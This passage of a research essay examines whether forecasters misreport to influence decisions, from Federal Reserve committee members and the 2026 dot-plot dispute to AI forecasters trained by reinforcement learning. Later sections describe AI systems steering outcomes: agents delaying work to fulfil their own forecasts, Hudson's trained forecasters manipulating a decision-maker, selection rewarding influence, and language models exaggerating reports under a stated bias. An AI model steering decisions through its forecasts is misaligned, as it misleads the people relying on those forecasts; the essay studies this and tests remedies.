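This test is more informative than a comparison of forecasts with votes. A member who expects high inflation for good reasons will be right about half the time, so the result will be near 0.5. But the test can't distinguish deliberate exaggeration from sincere overconfidence, which Adam and colleagues proposed as an explanation for private forecasts.

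The evidence for a difference between voters and non-voters is also weaker than Rülke and Tillmann's summary suggests. The gap between 0.57 and 0.64 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.06, so chance could easily produce it. Only seven bank presidents lack a vote at any time, so non-voters should supply fewer forecasts than voters, but the sample has 214 inflation forecasts from non-voters and 114 from voters. Some presidents who had a vote may have been counted as non-voters, or the two labels may be swapped.

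Nakazono (2012), in *Strategic Behavior of Federal Open Market Committee Board Members*, found that governors made forecasts close to the committee's previous consensus, while rotating members moved aggressively away from it. Nakazono suggests that governors want to present Congress with forecasts that fit the committee's policy, while the rotating members want to influence decisions.

Both groups would then be reporting strategically, in opposite directions. But governors work in the same building with the same staff, which could lead them to similar views without any strategy, while bank presidents live in different parts of the country and talk to different businesses. The rotating group also includes presidents who are voting that year, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of having a vote.

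Other researchers found no such effect, or the opposite one. Eichler and Lähner examined 440 forecasts by 39 members between 1992 and 2004 and found that bank presidents with a vote forecast slightly higher inflation than those without, by 0.035 percentage points. They say this contradicts Tillmann, and they cite a 2015 study by Sheng that found no difference between voting and non-voting presidents. However, their estimate compares averages, and the non-voters' average can look undistorted if those who want tight policy exaggerate upwards and those who want loose policy exaggerate downwards.

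### Local conditions, elections and appointments

Eichler and Lähner also found that bank presidents' forecasts of the national economy depend on unemployment in their own districts. When unemployment in a president's district was 0.73 percentage points higher relative to the nation (one standard deviation), the president's inflation forecast was 0.07 points lower relative to the committee's average, and the unemployment forecast was 0.02 points higher. For comparison, presidents' inflation forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Local unemployment had no significant effect on governors' forecasts.

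A president who sees local factories closing might forecast a weak national economy because they sincerely believe it is weaker than the statistics suggest, or because they want lower interest rates for their district. Eichler and Lähner looked for evidence of the second motive in the year before a president's re-election by the bank's directors. Local unemployment affected presidents' unemployment forecasts about three times as strongly in that year as in others, but its effect on their inflation forecasts barely changed. A one-point rise in local unemployment went with an unemployment forecast 0.07 points higher in the year before re-election, against 0.02 points at other times. Both effects are small, and the larger one has a wide margin of error.

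The estimated effect of local unemployment on inflation forecasts was also larger for non-voting presidents (0.118 points of inflation for each point of local unemployment) than for voting presidents (0.089), but the difference is smaller than the standard error of either estimate. Eichler and Lähner nonetheless describe the effect as "much more pronounced" for non-voters.

Differences between groups of members were clearer. With other factors controlled for, governors forecast 0.10 to 0.15 points less inflation than bank presidents. Members with ten years of earlier work in government forecast 0.12 points less inflation than those with none. Governors appointed by Democratic presidents forecast unemployment 0.065 points higher than those appointed by Republicans, though this difference was only marginally significant. Together, these factors and local conditions explained about a tenth of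 the variation in inflation forecasts.

### Strategy or sincere belief

Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, provide some of the best evidence that members' forecasts reflect sincere belief. They estimated what inflation each committee member since 1951 would expect if members learned from the inflation they had lived through. These estimates predicted how members voted and how strongly their speeches favoured tight policy, and helped explain why their inflation forecasts differed.

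Committee members do not choose when they are born, so the inflation they have lived through is not a strategic choice. If members who lived through high inflation expect more of it, they will both forecast higher inflation and vote for higher rates, so forecasts and votes will be correlated even without misreporting. But these members may also dislike inflation more, which would give them a stronger motive to exaggerate their forecasts. Lifetime experience can therefore explain where members' views come from without showing that they report those views honestly.

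The voting rotation offers a better test in principle. It follows a fixed schedule, so a president's beliefs should not change because a voting year has ended. If presidents' forecasts systematically become more extreme when they lose the vote and more moderate when they regain it, sincere belief alone can't explain the change. The most convincing study would follow the same presidents through voting and non-voting years, and look separately at those who favour tight policy and those who favour loose policy.

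Even a clear difference between voters' and non-voters' forecasts would not show which were honest. Non-voters might exaggerate to make up for their lack of power, or voters might moderate their forecasts to make agreement easier. Voters may also take more care because they share responsibility for the result.

Rülke and Tillmann, Schultefrankenfeld, and Eichler and Lähner all rely on much the same forecasts by the same few dozen people in the 1990s and early 2000s, so their studies are not independent replications. The ten-year delay has now passed for forecasts made up to about 2015, so researchers could repeat the comparisons for the years after the financial crisis and the first years of the dot plot.

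Concern for reputation may also affect members' forecasts. *Reputation and Forecast Revisions* (Tillmann, 2011) compared members' revisions between 1992 and 2000 with later outcomes. Members first forecast a given year in the July before it, then revised that forecast in February and again in July. In February they tended to change their forecasts too much, as if to show they had good information. In July, bank presidents and non-voters changed their inflation forecasts too little, as if reluctant to admit an earlier mistake.

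Tillmann also found that after 1994, when the Federal Reserve began to publish transcripts and short explanations of its decisions, members became more reluctant to revise their July inflation forecasts. This fits the idea that people guard their reputations more when others are watching. But the data include only two July rounds before the change, so something else that happened around 1994 could be responsible.

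### Projections aimed at the public

A committee can also mislead collectively, even if no member wants to influence the others. Businesses and workers may use its inflation projection when they set prices and wages, which makes it a performative forecast. As a simple illustration, suppose that inflation next year will be

1.8 + 0.4 × the published projection,

with both in percent. The only fixed point is 3%. The committee wants inflation of 2% and also wants its projections to be accurate, and it tries to minimize the sum of the squares of the two misses. The table compares four projections.

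| Published projection | Resulting inflation | Miss from the 2% target | Error in the projection | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 2.2% | 2.7% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

The committee does best to publish a projection of about 2.2%, even though it knows that inflation will then be 2.7%. Misleading the public helps because the false projection lowers actual inflation. If inflation were heading below 2%, the same committee would publish a figure that was too high. However, this works only while the public trusts the projections. If they missed in the same way every year, the public would begin to correct for it, and the projections would lose their influence.

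If the Federal Reserve behaved like this, its inflation projections would lie closer to 2% than its best private estimate. The Brookings Institution's *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* allows a rough check by comparing the committee's median projections with confidential staff forecasts, using 142 pairs from 2007 to 2017. The committee's median projection for overall inflation was higher than the staff's in 75% of cases and lower in only two cases. For forecasts one to three years ahead, the average difference was about a quarter of a percentage point.

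Inflation was below 2% for most of that period, so higher projections were usually closer to the target, as the model predicts. But the gap did not reverse when inflation was too high. In June 2023 the members' median for that year was 3.2% and the staff forecast was 3.0%, so the members' figure was further from the target. This is only one meeting, and a forecast made halfway through the year leaves little room for distortion, but the result does not fit the model.

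If members had knowingly moved their projections away from the best estimate, the projections should usually have been less accurate. In the Brookings comparison, the committee and its staff were almost equally accurate, and their errors were highly correlated. Tillmann cites an earlier study by Christina and David Romer, which found that the committee's inflation forecasts contained no useful information beyond the staff's. Tillmann suggests that reputational bias might be the reason. Neither comparison shows what members believed. Members may also have assumed a different interest-rate policy from the staff, which would make even honest forecasts differ.

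Steil shows in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless* that the Fed's median projection for inflation two and three years ahead is almost always very close to its 2% target. He argues that such projections describe where policymakers want inflation to go, and that presenting an aspiration as a forecast hides how uncertain the future is.

The instructions alone could produce this result. Members are told to assume the policy they consider appropriate, so a member who thinks interest rates can control inflation within two or three years will honestly project 2%. Such a projection reveals little about the economy, but it involves no misreporting. However, a reader might mistake it for an unconditional forecast and conclude that the committee expects 2% inflation whatever policy it adopts.

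Actual inflation had been above target for more than five years by September 2026, and was probably about 3.6% over the year to August, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). Misreporting could make forecast errors always fall on the same side, but so could a run of bad shocks. The Federal Reserve's *What is the Summary of Economic Projections?* explains that participants give the values they think most likely, which are not necessarily averages. This could also cause such errors, because the most likely value is lower than the average when there is a small chance of a large rise in inflation.

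Steil also argues that once members have published a projected path for interest rates, they have an incentive to vote for it even after new data have discredited it. A member who did so would be distorting a decision to make a forecast come true, like the crowdsourcing worker who names a time for taking a photograph and then keeps to it. The usual worry is that members distort forecasts to influence decisions.

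The charge is plausible but hard to test. A member who votes in line with an old dot may still hold the same view. A test would have to find cases where new information clearly favoured a different rate, then compare members whose earlier dots differed. The dots are anonymous for ten years, so outsiders cannot make that comparison for recent votes.

### The dispute over the dot plot in 2026

Kevin Warsh, who became Federal Reserve chair in 2026, declined to submit a projection for the dot plot at his first meeting. The plot of 17 June contained submissions from 18 of the committee's 19 participants (Saphir, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, 2026). The committee left interest rates unchanged that day, and Warsh opened a review that could change how the central bank makes decisions and communicates, according to The Straits Times (*Warsh kicks off new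 Fed era with sweeping review*, 2026). Campbell reported that Warsh announced five working groups and gave no guidance on future rates (*'We have a task force for that'*, 2026).

A chair who withholds a dot has no published path to defend later, which removes the incentive that Steil describes. But withholding a forecast can also change the published median. Suppose ten members favoured a rate of 3.75% and nine favoured 3.5%. The median dot would be 3.75%. If one of the ten submitted nothing, the median would fall to 3.625%, even though nobody had changed their mind or reported anything false.

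The review was still under way in the autumn. The task forces had members by late July, when Halaschak (2026), in *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards*, reported that they ranged from academics to chief executives, with support from Federal Reserve staff. In September the Federal Reserve (2026) published new projections as usual. *The Dots Say What Warsh Would Not* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a commentary on a small website, says that Warsh again submitted no dot. On 12 November, Kotok (2026), in *The Fed*, introduced a guest article about Warsh's five "planned" task forces, which suggests that the review was not close to finished.

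Critics of the dot plot mostly cite its poor forecasting record. Hoffman (2026) argues in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them* that the Federal Reserve has forecast badly for some time and that Warsh is probably right to think the plot is more trouble than it is worth. Steil adds that private forecasters have predicted inflation more accurately than the Fed.

There is also a good case for keeping the projections. The members' medians are a fairly close guide to the staff forecasts while those are still secret. The individual dots show how much members disagree, which a single statement from the chair would hide. The projections also create a record, and without named forecasts nobody could have studied whether members shade them. *Talk less, smile more* (Campbell, 2026) notes that the central bank has treated transparency as a guiding principle for decades, so ending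 the projections would be a large change.

Ending the dots, policymakers' published interest-rate projections, would not stop the committee from moving markets. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September attribute a rise in investors' expectations for interest rates partly to the committee's communications, while its chair was avoiding guidance about future rates. Without the dots, investors would still study speeches and interviews, which are harder than numbers to compare with outcomes.

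A less drastic reform would be to keep the forecast based on each member's preferred path of interest rates and ask for a second one based on a path common to all members. Differences between the second forecasts would then reflect members' views of the economy, and the committee could compare these forecasts with outcomes whenever it followed the common path.

### What carries over to AI forecasters

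Like an oracle AI, a bank president without a vote can influence a decision only through what they say about it. Tillmann's findings suggest that a forecaster with strong preferences and no other way to influence a decision may slant its forecasts more. The human evidence for this is mixed, and it would apply only to an AI system that had preferences about the decision.

An AI agent that both forecasts and acts is more like a voting member. If a company asks an agent when it will finish a project, the agent can make its forecast accurate by delaying work or cutting corners to meet the date. A good forecasting record would then partly reflect the agent's choices.

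AI forecasts can also contain hidden assumptions. A language model that forecasts a patient's recovery has to assume something about treatment. If it assumes that doctors will follow its advice, its forecast resembles a central banker's projection that inflation will return to 2%. The hospital can avoid this ambiguity by specifying the treatment in the question.

An association between forecasts and recommendations will be just as hard to interpret in AI systems as in committee members. But some influences on committee members have no obvious counterpart in AI systems, which have no home district and do not face re-election by a bank's directors. Nineteen copies of one model would also lack the variety of experience of nineteen committee members, so close agreement among the copies would be weak evidence that they were right.

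Researchers can, however, run experiments on an AI system that they could not run on a central banker. They can ask it the same question thousands of times, clearing its memory each time, and tell it in half the cases that it also has a vote.

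## Whether training teaches an AI forecaster to influence outcomes

An AI forecaster's tendencies come largely from its training, in which a developer scores its forecasts and adjusts the model. An ideal score-maximiser uses any influence it has over the outcome to raise its score. A trained system is likely to learn to do this only if its forecasts could change the outcomes used to score them during training, or if it learns a more general habit of seeking high scores and keeps that habit when it is put to use.

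### How developers train a forecaster

In 2026 developers usually train forecasters on questions that have already been answered. The model may read only news from before the answer was known. Reinforcement learning then uses its score as a reward, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes one such system, which started from GLM-4.5-Air, a publicly available language model released in July 2025. It used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. The model could not have memorised the outcomes because it was released before the events.

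Training repeats these steps:

1. The model receives a question, a list of possible answers and a past date.
2. It searches a news archive that returns only articles available by that date, reads the ones it selects, and can run short programs to do calculations.
3. It reports a probability for each possible answer.
4. It does all this 16 times for the same question and date. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
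5. The training program gives each attempt its negative Brier score as a reward, with a penalty for badly formatted answers, and subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts.
6. It then adjusts the model so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

The score on a single question depends partly on luck. If an event with a 70% chance happens, a forecast of 100% scores better than a forecast of 70%. Over many questions the luck averages out, and a strictly proper scoring rule favours honest probabilities.

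The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), normally also divides the rewards in each group by their spread, which spoils this property. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's reports cluster closely around 80%. Their Brier scores differ about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so dividing by the spread gives cases where it happens about four times their proper weight relative to cases where it doesn't. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training then pulls the reports towards 94%, and from there higher still. The resulting model would look like a forecaster that exaggerates to gain influence, but the cause would be a flaw in the training arithmetic. Ye and colleagues left the step out. When they restored it as a test, the model's probability scores got worse, though it picked the right answer about as often.

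On 230 later events, the model's average Brier score fell from 0.731 before training to 0.626 after. This score adds up the errors for all possible answers and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The trained model gave the highest probability to the correct answer 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. The crowd's forecasts were still better, but the gap in log score narrowed from 0.73 to 0.40.

Most of the improvement came from what the model reported after reading the evidence. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. When the model reading the articles stayed the same, using articles found by the trained model instead of the original improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Training of this kind therefore mainly changes how the model turns evidence into a probability, which is also the step where any shading would occur.

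### Which scoring rule to use as the reward

In theory, every strictly proper scoring rule rewards honesty when the forecast can't affect the outcome. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice by training the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with each of five different rules. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events for training and 965 others for evaluation. Each question came with summaries of earlier news. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

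| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), stricter at low probabilities | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), stricter near 50% | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 |

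All five rewards improved the model. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, but only by 0.0005. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models trained on the Brier reward and three on the log reward, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662, where lower is better). The log reward also gave a lower calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066.

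Beta(8,8) did worst. It penalizes a small error at 50% about 1,300 times as heavily as the same error at 10%. Fewer than 30% of the events happened, so many of the correct forecasts were probably low, where Beta(8,8) penalizes errors lightly. The result fits Oesterheld and colleagues' warning about training with very uneven stakes, but it comes from a single training run.

The repeated runs also show that steering would be hard to notice from average scores. The three Brier-trained models scored from 0.1635 to 0.1682, and they differed only by chance. In the inflation example, the best misreport improved the expected score by just 0.0027, which is less than that spread.

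### Why settled questions do not reward influence

A forecast made in training about an event from last year cannot change what happened. All 16 attempts at a question are scored against the same outcome, so their scores differ only because their forecasts differ, and no attempt can score well by making the event more certain.

For a report *x* and a true probability *f*, the expected Brier score is *x*² − 2*xf* + *f*. If the outcome is fixed, a slight increase in the report changes this score at the rate

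2(*x* − *f*),

which is zero when the report is honest. If the true probability moves by *a* for each unit of change in the report, the rate is

2(*x* − *f*) + *a*(1 − 2*x*).

In the inflation example, where *a* is 0.2 and the honest report is 70%, the second term is −0.08. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster following the full rate would raise its report to 76.7%. Training on settled questions follows only the first expression and stops at 70%. A model may well have learned from text that forecasts of inflation can raise inflation, but training on settled questions never rewards it for using that information.

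Ye and colleagues prove that their reward favours honest forecasts under the explicit assumption that the questions, the news archive and the outcomes do not depend on how the model forecasts. This is true in their training set, but it may stop being true once people act on the model's forecasts.

### Retraining on outcomes that forecasts have changed

After a developer releases a forecaster, its forecasts and their outcomes can become part of the next training set. The outcomes are settled by then, but the forecasts may have influenced them.

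In an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) analysed this cycle, in which a developer releases a model, collects the resulting data and releases a new model fitted to them. They distinguished performatively stable models, which retraining leaves unchanged, from performatively optimal ones, which score best when their own effects on the data are taken into account.

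They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The coin's basic lean is *μ* and the strength of the forecast's influence is *ε*. The stable forecast is *μ*/(1 − *ε*) above 50%, and the optimal forecast is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*) above 50%. With *μ* = 0.16 and *ε* = 0.2, the stable forecast is 70% and the optimal forecast is 76.7%, which match the honest and best-scoring reports in the inflation example. Repeated retraining leads to the stable forecast rather than the optimal one, and each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance.

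Retraining leads to the honest forecast because each round treats the latest outcomes as given. If the forecaster reported 76.7%, the true probability would be 71.3%, and the next round would move the report to 71.3%. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a stable forecast must be a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods share this property. One is no-regret learning, which in their version compares the forecaster's score with the scores other reports would have received on the same outcomes. In the long run, a forecaster does well by this standard only if its forecasts become accurate.

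Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the penalty for error has a suitable shape. They also show that it may not settle if either condition is missing. This happened in the intensive care unit, where retraining sent the single forecast back and forth between 20% and 90%.

Their original result described how the data respond to a model's parameters. This is awkward for neural networks because very different parameters can give the same forecasts. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead let the data depend on the model's forecasts and used repeated retraining to look for stable networks.

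The source of the new data also matters. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app that learns from its existing users and then makes predictions about future ones. In the worst case, existing users' reactions make the predictions come true, while the wider population's reactions make them false. A forecaster retrained on its own clients could then look increasingly accurate while becoming less useful to anyone else. The paper describes a general trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

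A stable forecaster can still settle on a 90% chance of a bank run, but retraining doesn't select a fixed point for its score.

### Four ways steering could still arise

Training methods that hold outcomes fixed do not reward steering them, but some trained systems may still do it. Hudson lists four ways this could happen even if nobody deliberately trains a model on the effects of its own forecasts.

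A model might search over possible reports and choose the one with the highest expected score. A developer could build this in, for example by having the model draft twenty forecasts, estimate the score of each and submit the best. The model could also learn to do something similar internally. If it estimates the scores with the event's probability held fixed, it will submit the honest report. If it accounts for how publishing each draft would change that probability, it will submit 76.7% in the inflation example.

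A developer might release several versions of a forecaster and keep the one with the best record. Even if each version learned only from settled questions, its record includes the effects of its published forecasts. Suppose that, in the bank-run example, one version tends to publish 10% and another 60%. Both are honest, with expected Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.24. After about a dozen banks for each version, this difference would exceed two standard errors, and the developer would keep the first version, thinking it more skilful. In the inflation example, the same comparison would take tens of thousands of forecasts, so selection favours steering mainly where forecasts strongly influence outcomes. Competition between firms could have the same effect without any one developer making the choice.

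A model trained on settled questions could learn to report either its honest probability or whatever will score best. Both rules give the same answers in training, so the training data can't distinguish them. They differ only when the model has information that its forecast can affect the event. The evaluations by Ye and colleagues and by Turtel and colleagues also use settled events, so the two rules would give the same answers there too.

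This is the hardest route to rule out and the most speculative. Reporting honestly is the simpler rule, and training never rewards the extra work of predicting how an audience will react. But a capable language model has already learned a good deal about how audiences react, and reinforcement learning rewards it for scoring well, whatever reasoning it uses.

**Other training methods.** The argument from settled questions relies on an update that compares reports while holding the outcome fixed. Future developers might not use gradient methods, which adjust a model in small steps in the direction that most improves its score. An evolutionary method, which keeps and varies the best-scoring systems, would reward influencing outcomes if it used scores from live forecasts. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried a modest form of this, using a genetic algorithm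 to improve a forecaster's prompts. That algorithm could reward influence only if the forecasts could affect the target used to score them.

### Experiments on selection among learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) provide the main early evidence for the selection route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They studied simple learners that could do better by changing their own future data, and called an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

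In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but lets the learner predict the first number perfectly in the next. Ordinary gradient training almost never led the learner to do this.

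The result changed when the researchers kept the same measure of performance but added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Populations trained this way often learned to make the false prediction, especially when they were large and replacements were frequent.

A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating raises the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learners to value only the current round, so the learners should always have defected. Gradient training produced defectors, but population-based training often produced cooperators.

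Cooperation also arose without selection among competing learners. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner mostly repeated its last move, so a cooperative move usually followed another cooperative move and came with a high reward. The algorithm credited the current move with a benefit that the previous move had produced.

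Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender that predicts which type of article a user will click. In the simulation, showing an article increases interest in similar ones, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically contained only one type of user. Better predictions alone might have caused some of this change, but among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it.

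They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. In the two simple tests, it brought the problem back down to near its original level, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. It did not work well in the recommender simulation.

Context swapping would not help with a bank run either. It removes the reward for making *later* predictions easier, but a published forecast of a run changes the outcome used to score that same forecast. Moving the forecaster to another city afterwards makes no difference, because it has already benefited.

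These experiments show that selection can reward influence even when gradient training does not. They do not show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers designed each environment to include an opportunity for influence and the learners were tiny by current standards. Later work has mostly developed the theory. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about. Some of that research therefore aims at performative optimality, which for a forecaster can mean deliberately steering outcomes.

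### Training on live forecasts

In live training, a developer would publish a forecast, wait for the outcome, and use the score to update the model. This would remove the main safeguard of training on settled questions, which is that the forecast can't affect the outcome. Whether live training teaches the model to influence outcomes depends on how the developer compares forecasts.

Suppose a model produces two reports for the inflation example, 70% and 80%. The table shows how each would score under either published forecast. Lower scores are better.

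| Published forecast | True probability | Expected Brier score of the 70% report | Expected Brier score of the 80% report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.202 | 0.208 |

If the developer publishes only one of the reports and scores both against the same outcome, the 70% report scores better than the 80% report whichever one is published. Publishing the 80% report makes inflation more predictable, but that improves both scores. In this case, GRPO cancels the reward for influence when it subtracts the group average from each score, much as zero-sum scoring would.

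Now suppose the developer publishes the two reports in two similar countries and scores each against what happens there. The 80% report gets a better score than the 70% report (0.208 against 0.210), so training favours the exaggeration. The same would happen if the model produced one report at a time and the training program compared its score with a fixed standard. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits an action with everything that follows from it. The model would take a very long time to learn from a difference of 0.002, but stronger influence would produce a clearer signal.

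A developer can avoid the problem by storing live questions until they are settled and then training on newly generated reports. This is the retraining cycle again, and if it converges, it leads towards fixed points.

Levy trained small language models on 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions that were still open. The models were rewarded for matching the current market price, without waiting for the outcomes, because a price gives a less noisy signal than a single yes or no. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched market prices more closely than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model.

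Scoring forecasts against market prices creates a different opportunity for influence. If a widely read forecaster published its forecast and the developer recorded the price an hour later, the forecaster could improve its score by persuading traders, without affecting the event. Persuading traders is usually easier than changing an election or a war, and the reward would arrive within the hour instead of months later. Levy's thesis did not observe this because its models had no such audience, but it is a risk for future systems.

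In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey forecasting systems built on language models. They list feedback between forecasts in use and the outcomes those forecasts predict as one of the problems that future methods need to handle.

### Hudson's training experiments

Hudson trained models in a setting that rewards steering, to test whether zero-sum scoring would prevent it. A decision-maker chooses among eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. Eight numbers describe the situation, and a randomly generated neural network sets the true probabilities of the outcomes. The forecaster predicts the outcome of every action. The decision-maker has randomly generated preferences and is more likely to choose actions whose forecast outcomes it prefers.

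The forecaster's reward is the log score for the action taken. In the version without safeguards, Hudson's training update also accounted for how a small change in each forecast would alter the body's choice of action, and how that would alter the score.

The unprotected forecaster became the most accurate on the actions the body took, because it moved the body towards predictable actions. Its average accuracy over all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the body's utility stopped rising at about that point.

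The problem reinforced itself. When the forecast for an action was poor, training pushed the forecaster to make the body avoid that action. Training also discouraged any improvement in the forecast that would have made the body more likely to take the action.

Hudson compared this with two versions of zero-sum training. One scored the forecaster against an identical copy of itself, which each training update treated as fixed. The other produced two slightly different forecasts from the same model by randomly switching off parts of the network, then scored each against the other. With both versions, forecasts kept getting more accurate, both for the chosen actions and across all actions, and the body's utility kept rising.

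A second experiment began with forecasters that had already learned to steer. Hudson tried both forms of zero-sum training, as well as blocking the part of the update that passed through the decision, and all three reduced the steering. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as blocking the update, as expected, since the two produce nearly the same adjustments. Competition between two different forecasts reduced steering faster and further, and gave the body the highest utility. Hudson suspects this is because the body tried a wider range of actions during training. Hudson writes in the paper's summary that zero-sum training can eliminate learned manipulation, but describes the effect in the detailed results as a large decrease.

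The main findings held when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, used more than two forecasters, or first trained the model on historical data. The last variation matters most for current systems, which are also trained first on historical data. It suggests that this initial training does not prevent a forecaster from learning to steer outcomes if later training rewards steering.

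The design assumes the most important step in the argument for concern, which is that training teaches the forecaster to gain from influence. Hudson passed the training update through the decision, so the update contained exact information about how to gain from influence. Training on settled questions never provides this. The experiments therefore test a remedy for steering and do not estimate how likely steering is to arise. They also assume that the training program can calculate how the body will respond to a small change in a forecast. No developer can calculate this for a real committee, so a forecaster would have to learn the response from experience or work it out from what it knows about people. The competing forecasts came from one small network with the same information, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work for separately built language models that had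 read different evidence.

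## Controlled tests of language models as advisers and forecasters

Researchers have tested language models that had a stated interest in a decision, models that had information about how someone would use their answers, and models that had to predict their own behaviour. But no published experiment seems to have let a model's forecast change the probability of the event it predicted.

### Advice from a model with a stated bias

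Hasani Balyani and colleagues built a test from Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk. A language model plays the hospital's forecaster. The researchers give it *x*, a number between 0 and 1, and tell it that it does best if the reader of its message chooses *x* plus a bias.

The study tested eight models at five levels of bias, using the same 200 values of *x* at each level. Four were chat models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B). The other four were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). One prompt gave only the rules, another told the model to maximize its payoff, and a third stressed honesty. Two later prompts added hints, bringing the total to 39,569 messages.

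When the bias was zero, the models reported *x* exactly. Otherwise they mostly reported *x* plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The table shows how much information about *x* the messages carried, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). It leaves out Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias | Models' messages | Most informative equilibrium |
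|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

A reader with a record of past messages and true values can subtract this constant bias. But if *x* is 0.40 and the model reports 0.52, a trusting reader would choose 0.52, which gives the model its highest payoff. The researchers had described the game as a single exchange, which gave the models no indication that the reader would have such a record.

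The results don't clearly show whether the models were being honest or lying. The models added the bias even when the prompt stressed honesty, and telling them to maximize their payoff made almost no difference. Most messages were bare numbers, so a message like "0.52" may have been a recommendation to the reader rather than a false statement about *x*.

### Why honesty paid in this test

The reader in the experiment was a computer program fitted to each model's messages. For each message, it chose the average value of *x* that went with messages of that kind. Its errors therefore average zero whatever the model does, and the model's expected loss is

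bias² + the reader's average squared error.

The model can reduce only the second term, by making its reports as informative as possible. A model that always reports *x* + 0.12 does as well as one that always reports *x*, because the program learns to subtract the bias. Both do better than a model that follows the most informative equilibrium, as honest reporting did in the hospital example.

The program never treated messages as literally true, as a trusting reader would, so exaggeration gained nothing and vagueness was a disadvantage. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show what models would do where vagueness is an advantage.

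None of the reasoning models used the equilibrium without a hint, but some could produce it when a later prompt gave the number of intervals without the boundaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The range was 20% to 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, and the chat models never stated a correct interval. The hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

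A model that states the right intervals may have recalled them rather than worked them out, because the formula is standard and probably appears in training data. To check this, the researchers gave the models an interval count that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%, and GPT-5.5 used the wrong count, sending labels such as "Interval 9".

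### How a faulty decoder reversed the result

The first analysis of the hinted messages hid the reasoning models' ability because the decoding program took the first number in each message and placed all these numbers on a single scale. This worked for bare numbers, but it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51.

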